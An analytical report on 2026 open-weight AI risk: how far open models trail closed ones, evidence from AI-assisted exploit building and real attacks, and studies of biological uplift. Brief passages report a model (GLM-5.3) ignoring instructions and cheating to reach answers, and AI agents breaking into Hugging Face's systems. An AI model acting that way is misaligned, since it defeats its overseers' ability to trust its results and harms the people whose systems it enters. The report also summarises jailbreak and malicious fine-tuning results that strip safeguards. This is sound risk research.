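For most of 2026, a reasonable summary is that open models trail released closed models by four to seven months. The best new open models have been closer than that on public tests, but open models in general are probably further behind on unfamiliar work. Tuning and unreleased models make the lag look too short, while careless testing makes it look too long.

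### Models that fit on a home computer

The leading open models need data-centre chips, so their lag is a poor measure of how far models that run at home trail the frontier. Epoch studied those separately in August 2025 and found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier "within a year or less".

On Epoch's September 2026 scores, the lag is still about a year for the better of two open models of about the right size, both of which fit on a gaming card at 4 bits per weight. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, released on 14 April 2026, scored 145.0. The first closed model to beat that score was OpenAI's o3, released 363 days earlier. Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 142.4 and was more than 15 months behind. The scores are uncertain by a few points, and shrinking the models to 4 bits would make them slightly less accurate.

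These scores also test Schneier and Waldo's 2023 premise that small community models were nearly as good as the largest ones. At the time, the largest LLaMA scored 109.7 and GPT-4 scored 126.2, a gap of 16.5 points. Vicuna, a popular chatbot that outsiders had fine-tuned from a LLaMA model, scored no better than that model. In April 2026, Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B was 13.5 points below the best closed model, so models that hobbyists could run at home had closed little of the gap. But someone with a gaming graphics card could now run a model far better than the original GPT-4.

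### Preparation time for defenders

AISI calls the lag "preparation time". While only closed models have a dangerous skill, defenders can use them to find weaknesses first. Once an open model has the skill, anyone can use it without a closed model's safeguards.

Anthropic tried to make use of this period in April 2026, when it gave its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected defenders instead of releasing it publicly. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an analysis written for Anthropic by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), reports that the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. It considers GLM-5.3 a similarly capable open model, so defenders had about five months before one arrived.

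Barry's estimate seems to conflict with this. If GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind, it matched the best closed models of early 2026, before Mythos Preview existed. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to stress the dangers of a free competitor. But both accounts could be right. Fasano and colleagues focus on one skill, building a complete working attack without human help, and a model can acquire that skill before it equals Mythos Preview across a set of tests. Defenders have to be ready when the first dangerous skill becomes available, so an average lag may overstate the time they have.

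Defenders who were not selected for early access have even less useful time, and patching takes up part of it. Early access lets defenders start sooner, and those who had Mythos Preview in April began two months before Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public.

Past lags also don't reliably predict future ones. AISI warns that the 4-to-7-month lag it found does not show whether open models will repeat the unusually large jumps in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

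### What could change the lag

Cloutier and colleagues argue that the gap moves in cycles: a closed developer jumps ahead with a new approach, then others work out what it did and copy it. They calculate that open models have caught up about twice as fast in each era as in the one before. An open model took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview, the first model trained to reason at length, and 4.8 months to pass Opus 4.5, which they treat as the start of the era of agents. But three eras are weak evidence of a trend, and the last figure would be six months if they had started from GPT-5.2. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and then grew until spring 2026.

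Moonshot's Kimi K3 narrowed the gap again in July. Interconnects judged that it would bring open models closer to the frontier than at any time since DeepSeek's R1. DeepSeek did well with R1 by switching to reasoning models very quickly, while Moonshot did well by scaling up data, training environments and other things that every developer already works on. That kind of progress should be easier to repeat, as long as Moonshot can pay for it. Distillation may also help open developers catch up, although how much it has helped is disputed. Longer safety testing of closed models would also shorten the measured lag, without making any open model better.

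Closed developers could pull ahead again by training models continuously on user feedback, as Interconnects suggests they may, because developers who only publish weights don't receive that feedback. Rising post-training costs could also widen the gap. Closed developers could also keep more of their best models to themselves. The real gap might then grow while the measured one shrank, because nobody can test an open model against an unreleased closed one.

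The risk from open models could grow even if they stay the same number of months behind closed ones. If closed models improve faster, they gain more ability in those months, and defenders have more to prepare for in the same time.

The lag also depends on a few companies continuing to release the weights of their best models. On 3 December 2026, the leading Chinese open model was 93 days behind closed models, and the leading American one was 177 days behind. If Chinese developers had kept their recent models closed, the overall lag would have been almost twice as long.

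## Evidence from cyberattacks

Hacking is a good place to look for harm from open-weight models, because testers have measured many times how well models do it, and attacks often leave traces. Attackers commonly start with a vulnerability, a flaw in software that lets an outsider do something its makers didn't intend. They then need an exploit, code that uses the flaw. By the autumn of 2026 an open model could write a working exploit for about $1,000, and sometimes for much less, but it is far less clear that this has led to more damage.

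### A simulated break-in

AISI's July comparison included a long test on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". The network has about 20 computers in four sections, and a complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled, having completed about a third of the attack without human help.

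The open models were also cheaper than the closed ones AISI compared them with. The table gives AISI's figures, which use the developers' advertised prices. The last column covers only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

| Open model | Closed model | Full run on a simulated network | Average task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | $46 against $85 | $6.12 against $15.17 |
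| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | $1.19 against $85 | $0.28 against $12.50 |

DeepSeek's $1.19 is the price of one attempt, whether or not it succeeds. On "The Last Ones", DeepSeek got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best hacking models even when it was new. Someone could make 71 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus, but the extra attempts help only if the model is failing through bad luck rather than because it lacks the skill for a particular step.

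These prices are also for the developers' own online services, where somebody could look at the requests. An attacker who wants privacy has to rent or buy hardware. At the rental prices given earlier, $46 pays for about two hours on a server with eight H100s, so a slow attack on private hardware could easily cost more than AISI's figure.

The simulated network is easier to attack than a well-defended real one. The test begins after the attacker has found a way in. Nobody is defending the network, and a model is not penalized for setting off an alarm.

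### How capable GLM-5.3 is

GLM-5.3 came out two months after GLM-5.2 and is much better at hacking. In the model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai calls this ability "emergent" and says it developed faster than expected. The improvement was at least partly deliberate, since Axios reports that Z.ai trained the model on hacking tasks to make it better at finding vulnerabilities. The company may not have expected the skill to extend as far as it did. Z.ai reports the largest gains in exploiting flaws, where GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's scores. Japan's AI Safety Institute found a similar result in its own tests, published on 30 October, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

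According to KrASIA, Z.ai acknowledged that GLM-5.3 is still better at finding flaws than at using them. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai compared it with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations. The two models were about level on CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming flaws, but Mythos 5 was far ahead on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks. When Z.ai timed both models on building attacks, GLM-5.3 finished 105 tasks in the first two hours and Mythos 5 finished 181. Over the next four hours, GLM-5.3 finished only 25 more, while Mythos 5 finished another 66.

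Two American assessments followed in September. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that CAISI called GLM-5.3 "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date" but put it about four months behind the best US models. Kimi K3, the previous open-weight leader in CAISI's tests, had scored 32% on ExploitBench, about half of GLM-5.3's result. Twelve days after CAISI's assessment, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic concluded that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on its own, much as Claude Mythos Preview could in April. The table includes the figures Vonk gives from both assessments.

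| Tester | Test | GLM-5.3 | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | CyberGym | 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8% |
| Z.ai | ExploitBench | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% |
| CAISI | ExploitBench | 61.1% | Best US score: 100% |
| CAISI | ExploitGym | 9.4% | Best US score: 44.4% |
| Anthropic | ExploitBench, complete exploits only | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
| Anthropic | Taking control of open-source programs | 4% of 100 tasks | Mythos Preview: 6% |

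The ExploitBench results differ so much because the testers counted differently. The test uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and scores progress through five levels, according to The Decoder. Anthropic counted an attempt as a success only if it reached complete control, and 12% of GLM-5.3's attempts did. CAISI took the best of three attempts at each flaw and gave credit for partial progress. If every flaw were equally hard, a model with a 12% success rate would succeed at least once in three attempts about 32% of the time. Partial credit would raise the score further.

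Anthropic's numbers are too close to rank the two models. Two equally good models would differ by six or more successes out of 410 about half the time, and a gap of two tasks in a hundred is even weaker evidence of a difference. The test with open-source programs is more informative, because GLM-5.3 sometimes succeeded where its predecessor GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero.

In a less structured test, an Anthropic researcher set GLM-5.3 to work for a day on a copy of a popular browser and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several previously unknown flaws and used them together to build a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. In another session, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash built a working attack from a known Chrome flaw in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention. Vonk puts the cost of that run at $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

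Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and it compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, which was already five months old, so GLM-5.3 looks closer to the frontier than it does in CAISI's comparison. But Anthropic is not the only source for the finding. The security firm Irregular ran 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it reached some answers by cheating, which would also make it an unreliable assistant for a criminal.

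### From a published fix to a working attack

Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 on a problem that affects almost all software. Developers often publish the code that fixes a flaw before the update reaches users, leaving a period that security specialists call the patch gap. During this period, anyone who reads the fix may be able to work out the flaw and attack people who still have the old version.

In the past, few people could use the patch gap because working backwards from a fix to an exploit took time and rare skills. Anthropic cites a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant in which 16 of 25 vulnerabilities took a month or more to exploit. Mythos Preview greatly shortened the work, building 8 working exploits from 18 recent Firefox fixes, but Anthropic controlled who could use the model.

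*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports a test in which Epoch gave the same kind of job to GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download. The test covered the six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October, and used only information that was public when each version came out. GLM-5.3 broke all six. It produced a web page that copied a file from a visitor's computer and sent it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking on anything. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The model had up to 48 hours, and its fastest attempt took 12. No company hosting the model blocked the work.

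The $1,000 covers only the final attacks. Epoch spent more than $100,000 in total on Firefox, including experiments to build a realistic test environment. A real attacker starting from nothing would probably spend an amount between the two, since a criminal could skip some of Epoch's research. The five-person criminal group in Zhang's sample profile, with $50,000 to $1 million, might be able to afford this, and attacking each further version of Firefox would be cheap.

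GLM-5.3 could not attack the newest versions of Firefox just by reading the fixes. It had to combine the published flaw with an unpublished one to get past the browser's other protections. Epoch reported the unpublished flaw to Firefox's maker, Mozilla, which fixed it in the version released on 27 October. That should make similar attacks harder, at least until someone finds another flaw to use in its place.

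Chrome withstood the same kind of attack, although Epoch spent about $100,000 on that attempt too. Ament and colleagues warn against reading much into this result, because better instructions or a stronger open model might succeed. Still, the two results together show that an attacker with GLM-5.3 cannot count on getting into a chosen target for $1,000.

### Between a flaw and damage

A Firefox exploit does no harm until the attacker puts it on a website, gets people with the vulnerable version to visit the page, and uses whatever access or data it yields. The attacker has little time to do this, because Firefox now ships updates every week. If the exploit takes two days to build, the attacker has about five days before the next version, plus however long users take to install it.

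An attack on a company usually needs more steps. The table lists the main ones and the evidence on how well open models perform them.

| Step | What the attacker has to do | Evidence on open models |
|---|---|---|
| Find a flaw | Discover one, or work it out from a published fix | GLM-5.3 was level with Mythos 5 on CyberGym |
| Write an exploit | Turn the flaw into code that works reliably | 50 complete exploits in 410 attempts, and six versions of Firefox |
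| Reach the victim | Find someone with the vulnerable software and deliver the exploit | Not part of the tests described above |
| Spread | Move from the first computer to the ones that matter | GLM-5.2 stalled at step 11 of 32, and GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 scenarios |
| Stay hidden | Avoid detection for long enough to finish | AISI's simulated network had no defenders |
| Profit or destroy | Sell data, demand a ransom or break something, and escape the consequences | Not part of the tests described above |

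The evidence is strongest for the first two steps and almost absent for the last two. According to Anthropic, writing the exploit used to be the hardest part of attacking through a recently fixed flaw, because few people could do it. If a model now does that work, the remaining steps will limit more attacks. Some of those steps are slow for reasons that have little to do with skill. For example, an attacker may have to wait for an employee to open a message or find a way to move stolen money.

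Many attackers can get in without a new exploit, through an administrator's page left open to the internet, a stolen password, or software that nobody has updated for years. For them, a model that can carry out several ordinary steps may be more useful than one that can break a modern browser.

### Whether an open Mythos would have been tolerable

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, several commentators expected serious trouble if attackers got hold of it. Lambert (2026) collects examples in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* The podcaster Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" in the hands of criminals or hostile states, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expected chaos. Anthropic wrote more cautiously that the consequences of such abilities spreading could be severe.

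In early October, Lambert argued that these fears were wrong. GLM-5.3 had crossed the same threshold, its weights had been public for more than a month, and there was little public evidence that much had changed. Lambert concluded that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos in April, there would have been more attacks, but they would have looked like an existing trend speeding up, and "the world would have been more or less fine".

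This argument was useful because it tested people's prediction against events. If an open model with these skills were enough to bring down essential services within weeks, the disruption should have been apparent by October. But a month without such disruption is weak evidence about what would have happened in April. By the time GLM-5.3's weights came out, selected defenders had been using Mythos Preview for more than four months and had found over 10,000 vulnerabilities. A leak in April would have given attackers the model before most of that work. Barry's estimate of the lag also suggests that GLM-5.3 is weaker than Mythos Preview overall.

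A month is also short for criminals to learn a new tool, build software around it and complete an attack, and victims often discover break-ins long afterwards. Having to find hardware to run GLM-5.3 privately probably slowed some criminals further.

A run of critical vulnerabilities in widely used software, including PHP and GitLab, followed later in October, and some people called it "Black October". On 30 October Lambert largely stood by the original argument but admitted being nervous about it. Lambert now doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive and difficult change in how the industry handles software, and gave more credit to safety researchers who had predicted a period of instability but not catastrophe. Lambert still distinguished between technology companies working extra hard to keep people secure and public infrastructure failing.

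With that revision, the disagreement is narrower than it first looked. Lambert and some of those who worry about open weights expect turbulence that people can manage. They disagree about how much turbulence the benefits of a release justify, and counting attacks isn't enough to settle that.

### What PHP2Shell proves

PHP2Shell is the best-known case from October. An estimated 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. On 21 October, its maintainers issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found them in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Those models are closed, so the discovery isn't direct evidence of what open weights have made possible.

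This case shows that AI can help find critical flaws in software that people have examined for decades. Open models have followed closely behind closed ones, so an attacker with a private copy of an open model may soon be able to find similar flaws. Here, defenders found the flaws first and reported them, which is the kind of head start AISI meant when it described the lag between closed and open models as preparation time.

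The head start was short. News of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would move faster than the fixes. TechTarget reported in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, among others, temporarily restricted access to their sites. Such disruption is harmful even if nobody breaks in.

By 26 October, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but there were no reports of mass attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). A break-in of this kind doesn't show whether the attacker used a model, or which one. Epoch's Firefox study makes it plausible that GLM-5.3 could have helped someone work backwards from the PHP fixes, but it isn't evidence that anyone did so.

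The number of newly disclosed vulnerabilities is a poor measure of harm, because a disclosure usually means that someone found a flaw and told the maintainers. Lambert points to a steep rise in disclosures, and to reports that the people who respond to attacks are overstretched. But a successful defence programme would also produce many disclosures, especially at first.

### Attacks on record

The reported attack on Taiwan's government comes closest to a case of serious misuse of an open model. Axios reported in August that, according to the security firm Dream, the attackers used "open-source AI agents". An agent consists of a model and the software that lets it use tools, and open-source agent software can use a closed model such as Claude or GPT as easily as an open one such as GLM. Axios did not name the model, so the case shows that the attackers used freely available software but not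 that they used open weights.

The theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October was larger but provides even less evidence about open models. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Futurism reported in November that Binance's investigation described months of preparation, in which the thieves held sham job interviews and hijacked one of Binance's own AI tools. The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that the other steps needed no AI. North Korean hackers were also robbing cryptocurrency businesses long before GLM-5.3 existed.

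In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's own agents, running on closed models, broke into Hugging Face's systems, and Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that a few weeks later OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open-weight models with advanced hacking skills. Brockman may have been right, but the breach shows that keeping weights private doesn't prevent harm from the models a company runs itself.

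None of these cases is a confirmed large attack with an open-weight model. Anthropic has published detailed accounts of criminals and spies using Claude to carry out much of a break-in, but it could do so because it had records of what the attackers asked for. Someone running GLM-5.3 on rented chips leaves no such records with Z.ai, and investigators examining the victim's computers may have no way to tell what wrote the code. The published accounts therefore don't establish that attackers prefer closed models.

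### Attackers without an audience

Joshua Saxe, who writes a newsletter on AI and security, regards this loss of visibility as the main danger. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, he argues that attackers using closed models had always risked exposure. They could open fake accounts and talk a model into helping, but the company kept a log. If it later discovered them, defenders could learn their methods, goals and targets. Saxe thinks this risk discouraged many attackers from relying on AI agents, and that GLM-5.2 removed it.

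Saxe expects criminals to start selling access to privately hosted models, as they already sell malware and stolen passwords. Such a service could spare attackers both the trouble of running a very large model and the risk of using an ordinary hosting company. Those companies can still see most attackers who use GLM-5.3 through them, even if Z.ai can't. A reader who commented on the essay was surprised that criminals hadn't taken up DeepSeek's V4 models more widely, and suggested that they found the models hard to run themselves and the hosting companies too risky.

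How much attackers gain from privacy depends on how well closed companies watch their customers. Anthropic found that simple methods got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of its simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude with its safeguards on. Other closed models did worse in separate tests. The Next Web reports that the non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of ways to defeat the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro across many kinds of request. An attacker can therefore get help from some closed models, but the developer can fix the weakness and review its logs.

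### Whether wide access favours defenders

In a second essay on 1 July, *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) argues that defenders may gain more than attackers when everyone has access to such models. There are many more defenders, and they have more computing power. They also control the software, so they can check it for flaws before releasing it, while attackers have to wait until it is in use. Saxe does not conclude that developers should keep these models from the public.

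Saxe also argues that defenders have more reason than attackers to change how they work, because defenders are losing. A skilled and well-funded team can already break into almost any organisation with traditional methods, so better tools add little to what it can achieve. Saxe points out that AI that can write convincing scam messages had been available for years by then and had not transformed crime. Reports from Google, Microsoft and others suggested that AI had mostly made existing methods more efficient.

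The argument about skilled teams is persuasive, but it doesn't cover unskilled attackers. Epoch designed its Firefox test to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. If such a person can now do work that used to require an expert, the number of capable attackers may grow even though the best ones improve very little. Nobody has good data on how many of these people would actually attempt an attack.

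Saxe's evidence from company reports also has a gap that follows from the first essay. OpenAI and Anthropic can describe how people misuse their own models, but they can't see private use of open weights. Their reports could show little misuse while attackers moved to models that nobody monitors. Evidence from victims would be more useful here, such as whether break-ins are becoming more common and whether attackers are exploiting flaws sooner after fixes are released. Either change would matter whichever models were responsible.

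Defenders' computing power helps most with finding flaws, but someone still has to write a fix, test it and get it onto millions of machines. Ament and colleagues make no claim about which side open models favour overall, but their recommendations are mostly about distributing fixes. They want developers to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, and to ship them faster than the weekly updates that Firefox and Chrome now provide.

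Browser makers can do that because browsers largely update themselves. A hospital with an old server may need to schedule downtime first, or may have no one on staff who knows the server needs updating. Saxe's own list of urgent repairs includes unprotected administrator pages, accounts without a second login check, and software with known flaws. AI can help find these problems, but an organisation still has to give someone the time and authority to fix them.

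## Evidence from biological weapons research

Biology is the hardest case for open release, because one attack could do enormous damage and defences are slow. A browser maker can release a fix for a security flaw within a week, but in the Covid-19 pandemic, regulators authorised the first fully trialled vaccines about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. Many countries waited much longer for doses. A contagious virus also spreads by itself, so an attacker doesn't have to reach each victim. Nobody can wait for a record of biological attacks before judging how dangerous open models are, as security researchers do with hacking.

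Making a biological weapon takes practical skill as well as information, which is the main reason for reassurance. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological attacks in the 1990s failed, and it caused its mass casualties with a chemical weapon, the nerve agent sarin. Biologists call know-how that is hard to write down "tacit knowledge". Much of the research is about whether a chatbot can make up for a lack of it. Researchers measure this as "uplift", meaning how much better people do at a task with a model than without it.

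### The 2023 dispute over Llama 2

The early debate was about whether chatbots gave users any more help than a search engine. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, the question was first raised by a classroom exercise at MIT in which, within an hour, chatbots named possible pandemic pathogens and suggested ways to obtain them.

For *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* (October 2023), Gopal, Esvelt and colleagues asked volunteers to play attackers who wanted to obtain and release the 1918 influenza virus, which scientists had reconstructed years earlier. The volunteers put openly malicious requests to two versions of Llama 2, Meta's own and one fine-tuned to stop refusing. Meta's version usually refused, but the altered one gave some volunteers nearly all the key information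 they would need to obtain the virus. Gopal and colleagues concluded that releasing the weights of more capable models would spread the means to cause a pandemic, however good the models' safeguards were.

Critics objected that the exercise had no comparison group using ordinary search. Much of the research on the 1918 virus was already public, so the volunteers might have found the same information without a model. The exercise did show that fine-tuning removes refusals, which few researchers had doubted.

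In early 2024, the research organisation RAND published a study in which 15 teams planned hypothetical attacks, some with the internet alone and some with a language model as well. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports that RAND found no significant difference (p = 0.64). With only 15 teams, the study could have missed anything but a large effect. It also tested models that were soon out of date.

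### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make the model as dangerous as it could, a procedure it called malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but who could not build a model of this quality from scratch.

OpenAI first used reinforcement learning to reward gpt-oss for complying with harmful requests. This brought refusals close to zero without reducing the model's general ability. For biology, OpenAI also trained the model to search the web while it worked, and gave it public and internal sets of biology questions. Some of the training material was laboratory instructions in which another model had inserted mistakes for gpt-oss to find. OpenAI did not release the altered model.

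*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* compared the result with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that does not refuse requests, and with three open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The table gives the paper's biology results. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran the last group of tests.

| Type of test | Against o3 | Against other open models |
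|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Long written answers about stages of an attack | Worse | No clear difference |
| Finding errors in published lab procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Diagnosing failures in unpublished lab procedures | Worse | Clearly better |
| SecureBio's four tests, on average | About level | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 |

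The released gpt-oss scored zero on the questions that needed long written answers because it refused to answer them. The fine-tuned version beat the human expert baseline on those questions but did not reach the expert baseline at finding errors in lab procedures, even though OpenAI had trained it specifically for that task.

Malicious fine-tuning improved performance on hacking tests much less than on biology tests. The original model never refused these tests, so there were no refusals to remove, and web searches rarely helped. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. None of the models, including o3, completed an attack on a simulated network without hints.

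OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capability available from open models, but would not advance it significantly. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group reviewed the tests and judged that even the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" capability. In biology, "High" means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

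This conclusion rested partly on a comparison with rival open models that OpenAI had not fine-tuned for harm, so the study probably underestimated them. The rivals may have been closer to gpt-oss than they looked, which makes the finding about gpt-oss's marginal risk more secure but also means the study probably understated what people could already do with open models. Most of the tests used harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, and all measured what a model could write, not what a person could do with its help. OpenAI also acknowledged that an attacker with better data, or one who resumed pre-training on biology, might get more out of gpt-oss.

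O3 was also a debatable ceiling. It was below the High level, but OpenAI had already treated a newer closed system, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology in July 2025. The study warned that open models could eventually reach that level through a series of small steps.

### Whether the conclusion holds in 2026

The open models of 2026 are much stronger. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam, the American company's first open-weight model, with 12 others, including gpt-oss-120b, on newer versions of SecureBio's four tests. On questions about laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens, all 13 models scored between 48% and 61%. SecureBio says 31% is enough to beat the median expert answering questions in their own field. On text-only virology questions, the best model scored 56%, compared with 21% for experts.

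OpenAI's claim that gpt-oss adds little is even better supported now, because people can download several better models. The claim that open models remain less capable than o3, a fairly harmless closed model, is out of date, because the leading open models have passed o3 on Epoch's general index. General ability is not the same as skill in biology, but it would be surprising if they had not passed o3 there too.

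Closed developers have also become less confident about their own models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices making biological weapons. According to Zhang, Anthropic went further in February 2026, saying it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. By June, the open model GLM-5.2 was about as good as Opus 4.6 at short hacking tasks. If open models catch up as quickly in biology, they will soon reach the levels at which closed developers add filters and monitoring.

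Reflection AI rates Beam's biological risk as "Limited", meaning that it adds nothing material to what comparable open models offer. OpenAI made the same kind of argument for gpt-oss, but Reflection AI's baseline is a more dangerous set of models. Reflection AI's biology tests also do not include a version of Beam fine-tuned for harm. Beam refused 65% of high-risk biology requests, one of the better results. Ten of the 13 models refused 36% or fewer, so many users would not need to remove the safeguards to get answers.

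### What novices can do on paper

In early 2025, AI models began to beat biologists on written tests. METR (2026) reports that o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But novices may not know what to ask a model, or when its answer is wrong.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues studied this with 57 novices in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026). Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions, alternating between working with AI models and without them. The other 47, who could program, did longer computer tasks either with AI models or without them. Everyone could use the internet, and the longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

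With AI, the novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is about three and a half times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe them as 4.16 times more accurate, but this figure appears to be a ratio of odds. Novices with AI beat experts without it on three of the four tests that both groups took, including those on virology and human pathogens. But the novices often did worse than the models did alone. Nearly 90% of the novices gave no sign of having had trouble with the models' safeguards.

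The exception was a long virology task on which AI made no measurable difference. Everyone had received the scientific paper that described the method. This fits the old criticism of the Llama 2 exercise, since a model is most useful when the right source is hard to find. The study's weaknesses are that participants knew whether they had AI, and that those answering written questions were paid by the hour with no bonus for correct answers, so they may have put less effort into the harder condition without AI.

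Planning an attack is closer to real misuse than answering questions. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* lists an uplift of 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 in Anthropic's planning trial, compared with 1.70 times for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. According to Zhang and colleagues, results like these contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4 with stricter safeguards.

Reflection AI ran a trial with open models in 2026. Twenty people with no more than an undergraduate education, none of it in science or engineering, had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus. Half used Beam and half used Kimi K3. An expert scored the plans, but nobody tested them in a laboratory. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, and 17 of the 20 participants scored zero.

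Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial can't establish this because it had no group without AI. Critics had found the same flaw in the Llama 2 exercise three years earlier. One participant in the Kimi K3 group scored 56 points, about 85% of the group's total. Reflection AI treats this person as an outlier, which is reasonable when comparing two averages. But one successful attacker is enough to cause a pandemic, so the best result in a group may matter more than the typical one.

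### What novices can do at the bench

Few studies have put novices in a laboratory, and the early ones were very small. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* lists an Anthropic trial with eight people, which found no evidence of uplift, and another pilot with ten. The AI group did somewhat better in the second trial, but the sample was too small to show much.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence. The research group Active Site recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions in a working lab over eight weeks. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet, and the others could also use the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with the safety filters off. The tasks represented the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, but used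 a harmless virus common in laboratories. Participants had to work out the procedures and choose the materials themselves.

Three of the tasks made up the core of the process, and 5.2% of the AI group completed all three, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. The table shows this result alongside some from Zhang and colleagues. The two studies tested different people, so only the comparison within each row is reliable.

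| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI | Experts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written questions on human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Written questions on virology | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Growing human cells in the lab | 55.3% | 68.8% | Not tested |
| All three core lab tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | Not tested |

The laboratory result does not rule out a benefit from AI. Only nine people completed the core tasks, far fewer than the researchers had planned for, so the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success. The AI group did better in four of the five tasks, and even members who failed to finish generally got further through the steps. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is compatible with no benefit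 or a substantial one, but probably not with the very large gains that novices made on written tests.

If the gap is so large because novices lacked manual skill, better chatbots may not help much. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, which supports this explanation. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given them wrong advice, such as telling them to use the wrong pieces of DNA. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, which removes one obstacle, although nobody can tell from a transcript whether a novice would have carried out the correct advice successfully.

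*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that inexperience never did much to prevent misuse, because the simplest routes to it need only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives this argument some support, since more than half of the internet group managed cell culture, which researchers had expected to be difficult to learn without a teacher. The same group's results on the later steps are evidence against it.

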